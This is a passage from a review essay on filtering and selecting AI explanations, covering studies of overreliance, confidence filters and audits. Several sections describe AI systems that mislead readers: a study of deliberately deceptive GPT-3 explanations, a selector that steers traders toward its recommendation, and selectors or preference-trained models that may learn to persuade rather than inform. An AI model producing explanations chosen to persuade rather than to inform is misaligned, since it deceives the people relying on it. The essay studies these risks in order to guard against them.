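None of this shows how much time programmers would have saved. The records show what they did with each suggestion, but not how they would have worked without it. The researchers say measuring productivity would require a user study, and they note that a rejected suggestion may have been useful. GitHub has since put a simple version of the method into Copilot and found that similar filters raise the acceptance rate, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean faster work.

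Acceptance is a particularly poor guide when a system also chooses what to suggest. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used an acceptance model to choose the best fragment. When the prompt already included some of the solution, the model chose a fragment cut off within the first fifth on more than 60 problems, and just the first token on at least 40. Short fragments contain less to object to, so explanations chosen by acceptance could also become shorter and vaguer, which would reduce reading time without helping the reader.

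What the reader is doing also matters. In an earlier study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labeled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%. A filter that scores only the text of an explanation would not account for whether the reader has any use for it at that moment.

*Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a similar filter by whether the code is correct rather than whether users accept it. The system, HonestCoder, generates 20 programs for each request and measures how similar they are in wording, structure, data flow and meaning. If the average similarity is below a threshold, HonestCoder replies that it cannot solve the request.

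They tested it on Python and Java problems with four language models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The similarity score separated problems that a model could solve from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74. The researchers also asked each model whether its code was correct and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as a score, which did much worse, at 0.49 to 0.56. The filter removed some incorrect programs, but also some correct ones.

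The saving in developers' time is again an inference, because no developers read the filtered programs. Li and colleagues instead cite a claim that reading a program takes ten times as long as writing it. They also counted a problem as solved if any of five programs passed all the tests, so someone who received all five could still have to read four incorrect ones to find the one that works.

### Experiments with readers

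The earliest of the three older experiments on selection, in *Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022), used the trivia game Quizbowl. Players competed to answer questions that appeared one word at a time. An AI always displayed its best guess, and a selector chose one of 20 combinations of explanations to add for each question. The possible explanations were the AI's alternative answers, similar questions from its training data, highlighted words, and advice on whether to answer now.

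The selector learned from each player's results. It predicted how well the player would score with each combination, and sometimes tried less familiar ones to see whether they worked. Correct answers earned more points the earlier they came, with 0.3 points halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end. Explanations that slowed players down therefore tended to lower their scores, so this is one of the few measures that account for reading time.

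Twenty crowd workers each answered 60 questions, and 20 Quizbowl enthusiasts played a tournament with 144 questions. In both groups, players who saw selected explanations had the highest average score of any human condition. Enthusiasts who saw selected explanations beat both the AI alone and enthusiasts who saw every explanation. Crowd workers who saw selected explanations did about as well as the AI alone and only slightly better than crowd workers who saw every explanation. Each of the five human conditions had only about four crowd workers, so one strong player could have changed the result.

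The selector also learned slowly. It first favored the list of alternative answers and settled on highlighted words only after about 60 questions. An auditor who reads a few dozen explanations might finish before the selector has learned anything about her.

The more recent *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also supports the idea that no single kind of explanation suits every task. In its experiment, 340 people tried to predict a model's decisions using feature weights, decision rules or both. Weights helped most when the model was judging wine quality, and rules helped most when it was judging whether mushrooms were edible. The experiment did not test a system that chooses between weights and rules.

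In *Selective Explanations: Leveraging Human Input to Align Explainable AI*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) selected parts of an explanation instead of choosing between whole explanations. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They saw an AI's prediction for each review, with the ten words that had most influenced it highlighted. A second model predicted which of these words a person would consider relevant, and the display grayed out the others, such as "this" and "movie".

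In the first study, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews. Those in the selection groups had first marked relevant words in ten other reviews, so that the system could learn their preferences. They felt they understood the AI better, but they found the task more demanding, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers attribute the accuracy result to the fixed set of reviews, because most errors came from two of them.

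The second study had 161 participants and used the judgments of earlier participants, so nobody had to mark words first. Among the participants who saw randomly drawn reviews, about half of the total, selection raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced agreement with incorrect predictions from 44.4% to 31.5%. For the other half, who saw the fixed set again, selection did not improve accuracy.

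The AI was wrong on half of the test reviews, so the measured benefit was larger than it would be in ordinary use. The reported rates imply that people agreed with correct predictions about 94% of the time without selection and 95% with it. If the AI were right 80% of the time, which is close to its real accuracy, and people behaved the same way, selection would raise their accuracy by about four percentage points instead of seven.

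Selection saved no measurable time in the second study (p = 0.76). Participants seemed to work faster in the first study, but Lai and colleagues attribute this to the practice they got while marking words. Graying out words makes a display easier to take in, but people still have to read the review.

A larger experiment from Google DeepMind is the best recent evidence on using confidence to divide work between people and an AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the agreement among its judgments served as its confidence score. The system used the AI's rating when confidence was above 0.62 and sent the other 280 sentences to people.

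| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

This worked because people were right on 71.3% of the uncertain sentences, while the AI was right on only 60.5%. The researchers chose whichever of a few thresholds gave the highest accuracy on these same sentences, so the gain from 87.7% to 89.3% is probably slightly overstated.

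People had to rate only 15% of the sentences, but this probably saved less than 85% of their time. In the first round, people rated the full set at 25.2 sentences per hour. A second group, who had search results and evidence, rated low-confidence sentences at 14.8 per hour. At one rating per sentence, the full set would take 76 hours and the 280 uncertain sentences would take 19, or a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough because the two groups worked at different times and the second had more to read. Still, estimates based on coverage alone overstate the time saved when a system handles the easy cases, because the sentences left for people each take longer.

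The researchers also varied how much of the AI's work people saw, in ten groups averaging 72 participants each. On the 280 uncertain sentences, showing only search results and selected quotations, without the AI's explanation, was most useful and raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did not do significantly better than people with no help, because they benefited when the AI was right but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

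The benefit did not last. In a later round, with about 470 participants per group, people's unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped significantly, and a display with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Practice had reduced the benefit $B$ below the threshold at which the same help was worth reading.

Jain and colleagues measured accuracy with real readers, but their system sent people the cases with low confidence, whereas an explanation filter shows people the explanations with high confidence. None of these experiments compared how long people took to read only the explanations that passed a reliability filter with how long they took to read all of them, so the halved reading time in the auditor's example is still only a calculation.

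### Selecting explanations by their effect on the reader

A system can also choose explanations by predicting what the reader will do after seeing them. *Dynamic Explanation Selection Towards Successful User-Decision Support with Explainable AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes such a system, X-Selector, built for a stock-trading simulation. Participants started with three million yen and traded one company's shares for 60 virtual days. Each day, they placed a provisional order, saw an AI's prediction of the share price with some explanations, and then placed their final order.

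The AI estimated the chances that the price would rise, fall or stay about the same. For each of these outcomes, there was one image showing which parts of the price chart supported it and two written arguments. Showing or hiding each of the nine explanations gives 512 combinations. One model, trained on earlier participants, predicted the order $d$ that a person would place in situation $s$ after seeing combination $x$. A second model recommended an order. X-Selector chose the combination expected to bring the two closest together:

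$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\ \text{distance}\big(P_{\text{user}}(d\mid s,x),\ P_{\text{recommended}}(d\mid s)\big)$$

The researchers tested two trading periods. The AI's predictions were 75% accurate in one and 33% accurate, no better than chance, in the other. In the accurate period, the 39 participants with X-Selector generally earned more than people who saw all nine explanations or only those for the most likely outcome. In the inaccurate period, the 35 participants with X-Selector earned less than people who saw all nine explanations. The comparison groups came from an earlier experiment, so differences between the participants may have contributed to both results.

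An obvious objection to X-Selector is that it steers its users. It selects whichever explanations move the reader toward its recommendation, even when the recommendation is bad, whereas under the cost threshold, showing an explanation is beneficial only if it is correct. OpenAI's GPT-4V had written arguments for all three outcomes, so fluent text was always available to support a rise or a fall. The researchers hid the recommended order from participants to give them more autonomy, but this also prevented participants from knowing which way the explanations were pushing them.

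One reply is that every way of showing explanations influences people, including showing all of them. In Fukuchi and Yamada's earlier experiment, people who saw all nine explanations earned less when the AI was accurate, and more when it was inaccurate, than people who saw only the explanations for the most likely outcome. The full set included arguments against the AI's prediction, which may be why it helped when the AI was inaccurate.

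A better reply is to change the selector's objective. Feng and Boyd-Graber's selector was optimized for a high score rather than agreement with the AI, so an explanation that led a player to reject a wrong guess counted as a success. This largely answers the objection when the system soon receives the right answer, as in a trivia game. But an auditor may never find out whether an explanation was correct, and a selector trained on her approval could learn to choose explanations that persuade her rather than help her.

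Fukuchi and Yamada suggest steering less strongly when the AI performs badly. That would limit the damage if the system can detect a bad period before people lose money.

Other replies rely on the reader keeping control. Feng and Boyd-Graber left the final decision to the player, but control over a decision helps much less if the system has hidden the only evidence that would have changed it. Lai and colleagues say that the goal of selection is to keep people from being overwhelmed, not to deceive them, and that people should control what they see. Their display grayed out words without removing them, so a reader could still notice that the AI had relied on an irrelevant one.

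A more defensible design would apply the reliability threshold first and use predicted effects only to choose among the explanations that pass. It would also show the recommendation and make the withheld explanations available on request. Developers could test for steering by having the system give deliberately wrong recommendations. If the selected explanations increase agreement with wrong recommendations as much as with right ones, they are persuading readers without helping them judge whether a recommendation is right.

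## When a confident explanation is wrong

The harm from confident errors depends on how many pass the filter and how often readers believe those that do. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Several experiments have measured overreliance on explanations and give some idea of which errors people catch.

### How often readers believe wrong explanations

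*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 80 crowd workers judged whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players write claims to fool others. Some workers saw only the claims, while others also saw an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which included its verdict. The explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims in the test set. When the verdict was wrong, people who read the explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw only the claim.

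Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers had prepared the chatbot's responses with commercial AI systems, varying whether the answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

The table compares these two experiments with the exam-question study by Palod and colleagues.

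| Experiment | Correct answers accepted, without explanation | Correct answers accepted, with explanation | Wrong answers accepted, without explanation | Wrong answers accepted, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 61% | 87% | 51% | 65% |
| Kim and colleagues | 67% | 78% | 78% | 83% |
| Palod and colleagues | 60% | 74% | 54% | 58% |

In the first row, people without an explanation didn't see ChatGPT's verdict either, so their figures show how often their own judgment happened to match it. In the second row, people accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

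In all three experiments, explanations led people to accept wrong answers more often, but they had a larger effect on acceptance of correct answers. At the rates in the second row, explanations improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 30% of the time. So explanations can help on average and still do serious damage when they are wrong.

People do catch some errors, often because an explanation contradicts itself. One of the chatbot's responses stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations were contradictory, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap. But Si and colleagues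 also found that contradictions were the most common reason people gave when they correctly rejected a wrong explanation.

Longer explanations seem to make people more confident in an AI's answer without helping them judge whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. With ordinary explanations, these estimates separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. In a second experiment, answers came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of how sure the model was. People were most confident after the long explanations, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long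 explanations and 0.57 for none.

Explanations can also improve people's opinion of the system as a whole. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested systems that answer questions about images. For half of the items, they secretly gave the system a grayscale image, which made it answer incorrectly, while participants saw the same image in color. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw explanations.

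On the grayscale items, people who saw explanations rated the systems higher on every ability, including the ability to recognize colors, which rose from about 1.7 to 2.2 out of 5. The effect was modest, and both ratings were low because participants could see that the answers were wrong. One system had to name the season in a grayscale photograph and wrongly answered fall, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had guessed the green from context. The explanation was partly right about the photograph but gave a false impression of what the system could detect.

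Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied explanations that a language model had written to mislead (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, 2024). They had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then showed them feedback from an AI and let them revise their ratings. Wrongly labeling a false headline as true raised belief in it by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

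GPT-3 wrote five candidate deceptive explanations for each headline. The researchers ranked them by relevance and lack of repetition, kept the best, and then checked the facts and the logic. The experiment therefore shows the effect of wrong explanations selected for quality, rather than a random sample. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against them. Explanations whose reasons didn't support their conclusion were less convincing for false headlines, which fits the findings about contradictions.

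Some of the labels may be wrong. In a published example from the trivia set, the statement that a plane's black box is black is labeled true, and an explanation that it is bright orange is labeled deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange. The results above come from the headlines, so this particular mistake doesn't affect them.

Most of these experiments used models that are several generations old. Palod and colleagues used somewhat newer models from DeepSeek, and their results are consistent with the older findings, although their groups were small. They also found that readers are poor judges of which explanations help them. When people rated a model's reasoning trace (the text it writes while working on a problem) as helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers and were right 56% of the time, compared with 36% accepted and 67% right when they rated it unhelpful.

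### What a filter changes

The auditor in the earlier example has 100 explanations, 40 of them incorrect. If she read them unfiltered and believed 60% of the incorrect ones, which is close to the rates that Si et al. and Palod et al. measured, she would believe 24 errors. A filter lets through only five incorrect explanations. Even if she trusted the filter and believed 95% of the errors she saw, she would believe only about five.

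The filter prevents about 19 mistakes, but her chance of catching each remaining error falls from 40% to 5%. This assumes that she accepts 60% of errors without the filter and 95% with it, and the 95% has less support than the 60%.

None of the experiments above told readers that the explanations had passed a filter, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether telling readers this raises trust. Some participants in the study by Kim and colleagues wrote that links to sources made an answer more credible, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were much more confident in an answer that began with "I am sure" than in one that began with "I am somewhat sure". A note that an explanation has passed a reliability check could plausibly raise trust in a similar way.

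People can also accept a larger share of wrong answers without any change in their attitude, because a filter may remove the errors that are easiest to notice. In the data from Kim and colleagues, people agreed with about 80% of the wrong answers that had explanations. If a filter had removed the contradictory explanations, the rate for the rest would have been 83%. This increase is small, but it might be larger if the filter also removed vague or badly written explanations.

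Whether filtering makes a particular error more dangerous depends on how likely that error is to pass. Let $s$ be the probability that it passes, $a_0$ the probability that the reader believes it without a filter, and $a_1$ the probability that she believes it once it has passed. Filtering raises the risk if

$$s\,a_1>a_0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>\frac{a_0}{a_1}$$

With acceptance rates of 60% and 95%, filtering makes an error more dangerous if the error passes the filter more than about 63% of the time. The average error in the example passes only 12.5% of the time (5 out of 40), so filtering makes most errors much less dangerous.

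This matters most when a few errors are very harmful. Suppose that believing 39 of the 40 incorrect explanations would waste one hour of the auditor's company's work each, while believing the other one would waste 1,000 hours because it conceals a serious fault.

| Situation | Errors believed, on average | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 24 | 623 hours |
| Filter, with the costly error as likely to pass as the others | 4.75 | 123 hours |
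| Filter, with the costly error certain to pass | 4.75 | 954 hours |

In the last two rows, the filter has the same coverage and selective accuracy, and the auditor believes the same number of errors, but the expected cost differs by a factor of almost eight. The usual measures of a filter can't reveal this difference because they weight every error equally. If costly errors are rare, a labeled sample of a few hundred explanations may not contain any, and nobody will know how often they pass the filter.

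Some serious errors will probably pass reliability checks easily. An agreement filter lets through mistakes that a model makes consistently, and scoring explanations by plausibility tends to favor those that leave out an embarrassing reason. Someone who can query the filter could also mislead an auditor by generating many false explanations and keeping one that passes.

Training could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models trained on human preferences learn to write the detailed, confident explanations that people like. They also offer a simpler hypothesis, that after giving an answer, a model continues with whatever text best fits it. Neither hypothesis is established. If the first is right, filters trained on human ratings are a particular concern, because they would tend to give high scores to the same convincing style that the explaining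 model has learned to write.

### Showing the confidence score

A filter could display a confidence score with each explanation it lets through. The score would take almost no time to read. The bare statements of confidence used by Steyvers and colleagues had a median length of nine words, compared with 64 to 115 for long explanations.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers kept only the responses from their second experiment whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For example, they kept a response that said "I am not sure" only when that confidence was low. People's estimates for these responses were better calibrated than estimates based on ordinary explanations, and they better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

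But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but usually didn't know a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Palod and colleagues cite a similar result from 2020, in which confidence scores improved people's trust in an AI but not their decisions. An auditor may benefit more than these participants, because she can investigate a doubtful explanation by other means.

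A displayed score can help with errors that barely passed the threshold, but it can't help with the most confident errors and may make them worse. In the earlier table of ten explanations, the incorrect one in third place would appear with a score of 0.85, giving the reader another reason to believe it.

### Showing a competing explanation

A system can also show an argument against its own conclusion. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT explain why each claim was true and, separately, why it was false, then showed people both explanations. They also tried showing people Wikipedia passages, with and without ChatGPT's ordinary explanation. The table gives people's accuracy separately for claims where the ordinary explanation was right and claims where it was wrong.

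| What people saw | Ordinary explanation right | Ordinary explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ordinary explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and ordinary explanation | 87% | 43% |

Seeing both sides raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when the ordinary explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when it was right. Each group had only 16 people, but both differences were statistically significant.

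Palod and colleagues found the same pattern. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted 47% of wrong answers and 68% of correct ones, compared with 58% and 74% for people who saw only arguments in favor. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the differences could be due to chance. In their results, both the two-sided explanation and a summary of the model's reasoning helped people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, though the summary helped less. The researchers describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that did both.

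Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how reliable the explanations are. If a share $p$ of the ordinary explanations are right, the figures from Si and colleagues favor showing both sides when

$$0.21\,(1-p)>0.14\,p$$

This holds when $p$ is below 0.60, or below about 0.64 using the figures from Palod and colleagues. If people respond to filtered explanations as they did to those in the experiment, then after a filter has raised selective accuracy to 90%, they would be right about 82% of the time with ordinary explanations and 71% with explanations for both sides.

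The calculation changes if believing an error is worse than doubting a correct explanation. At a reliability of 90%, showing competing explanations is better if believing an error is more than six times as bad (about five times with the other study's figures). This suggests showing competing explanations only when an error would do serious harm or when an explanation scored just above the threshold.

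A second explanation roughly doubles the amount of text, and the reader still has to decide which side is right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated the error, while its argument against correctly ranked him fifth. Some readers chose the wrong one. ChatGPT sometimes gave the same verdict when asked to argue each side, and this failure helped other readers. People mentioned that the two explanations agreed in about 27% of the reasons they gave for their judgments. A more capable model might argue for a false claim more consistently, which would remove this clue.

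### Showing evidence and reasons for doubt

Evidence lets readers check an explanation instead of judging how convincing it is. For answers without an explanation, Kim and colleagues found that adding links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with correct ones from 67% to 73%. When the answer already had an explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 83% to 77% and added about 23 seconds per question. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links an AI provides.

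The passages in the study by Si and colleagues protected people better against wrong explanations, but people needed 2.5 minutes per claim with passages, compared with one minute with an explanation. Suppose an auditor replaced 100 explanations, 90 of them right, with passages like these. She would spend about two and a half hours more and avoid about two errors she would otherwise believe, but she would make about seven additional mistakes where the explanation would have led her to the right answer.

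People shown passages and explanations together took 2.7 minutes. They were right on 43% of the claims with wrong explanations, which was not significantly better than with the explanation alone, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit.

One possible reason is that an explanation makes people less inclined to consult the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) varied the explanation, the AI's stated certainty and the correctness of its advice in a fact-checking task, and let participants open the underlying evidence. Participants relied on the evidence in every condition, but opened it less often when they had an explanation in words. Kim and colleagues had seen a similar drop, from 28% to 25% of correct answers with links, but it was too small to be conclusive.

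Participants in Warren's experiment turned to the evidence when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is sensible but gives little protection against confident errors, which often seem adequate and correct. It may be better to show the evidence first, or to show it alone, which worked best in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment.

Sources of this kind can show that an explanation is true of the world, but not that it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, an arithmetic textbook can't show whether Claude carried the 1. Evidence for a claim about a model comes from testing that model, such as with a removal test.

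A system could also explain where its uncertainty comes from. A reader who sees "two of the passages give different dates" knows what to check, which she wouldn't know from "Uncertain: 70%". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a method for explaining sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking. Reading such an explanation takes only a few more seconds, though following it up takes longer.

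This approach has two weaknesses. The extra text may reassure people, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations increased their confidence. More fundamentally, a system can't explain uncertainty about a problem it hasn't detected. The method should work best on errors that already lower the confidence score, and worst on mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### Checking random samples

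Random checks can find errors that the filter misses and the reader doesn't suspect, because they don't depend on how convincing an explanation is. The checks have to use different evidence from the filter, or they may only repeat its mistakes.

Suppose the auditor picks 10 of the 50 explanations that passed and spends ten minutes comparing each with the case file. In those 100 minutes, she has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five errors. If she finds none, the error rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

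She checks 20% of the explanations, so her chance of finding any particular serious error is only 20%. Random samples are therefore better for estimating how often a filter fails than for catching rare, serious errors. If a dangerous kind of error makes up 1% of the explanations shown over a longer period, she would need about 300 checks, or 50 hours, for a 95% chance of seeing one. She can do better by sampling more of the cases where an error would be serious, as long as she corrects for the uneven sampling when she estimates the overall error rate.

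She also needs to check a sample of the withheld explanations to learn what the filter discards. Checking ten takes two hours. In the example, about three of the ten would be correct, which would mean the filter discards a good deal of useful material. These checks also give her labels from the whole range of scores, which she needs to tell whether lowering the threshold would help.

Random checks measure the filter's errors but not the reader's vigilance. To measure vigilance, the auditor's employer could mix known errors into the explanations she reads and record how many she catches, much as Saunders and colleagues planted flaws in summaries. The known errors should resemble the ones that pass the filter, and somebody has to point them out afterwards so that she doesn't act on them. At two minutes each, 20 planted errors would take her 40 minutes to read. She would find about eight of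 them if she still caught 40% of errors, and about one if that rate had fallen to 5%.
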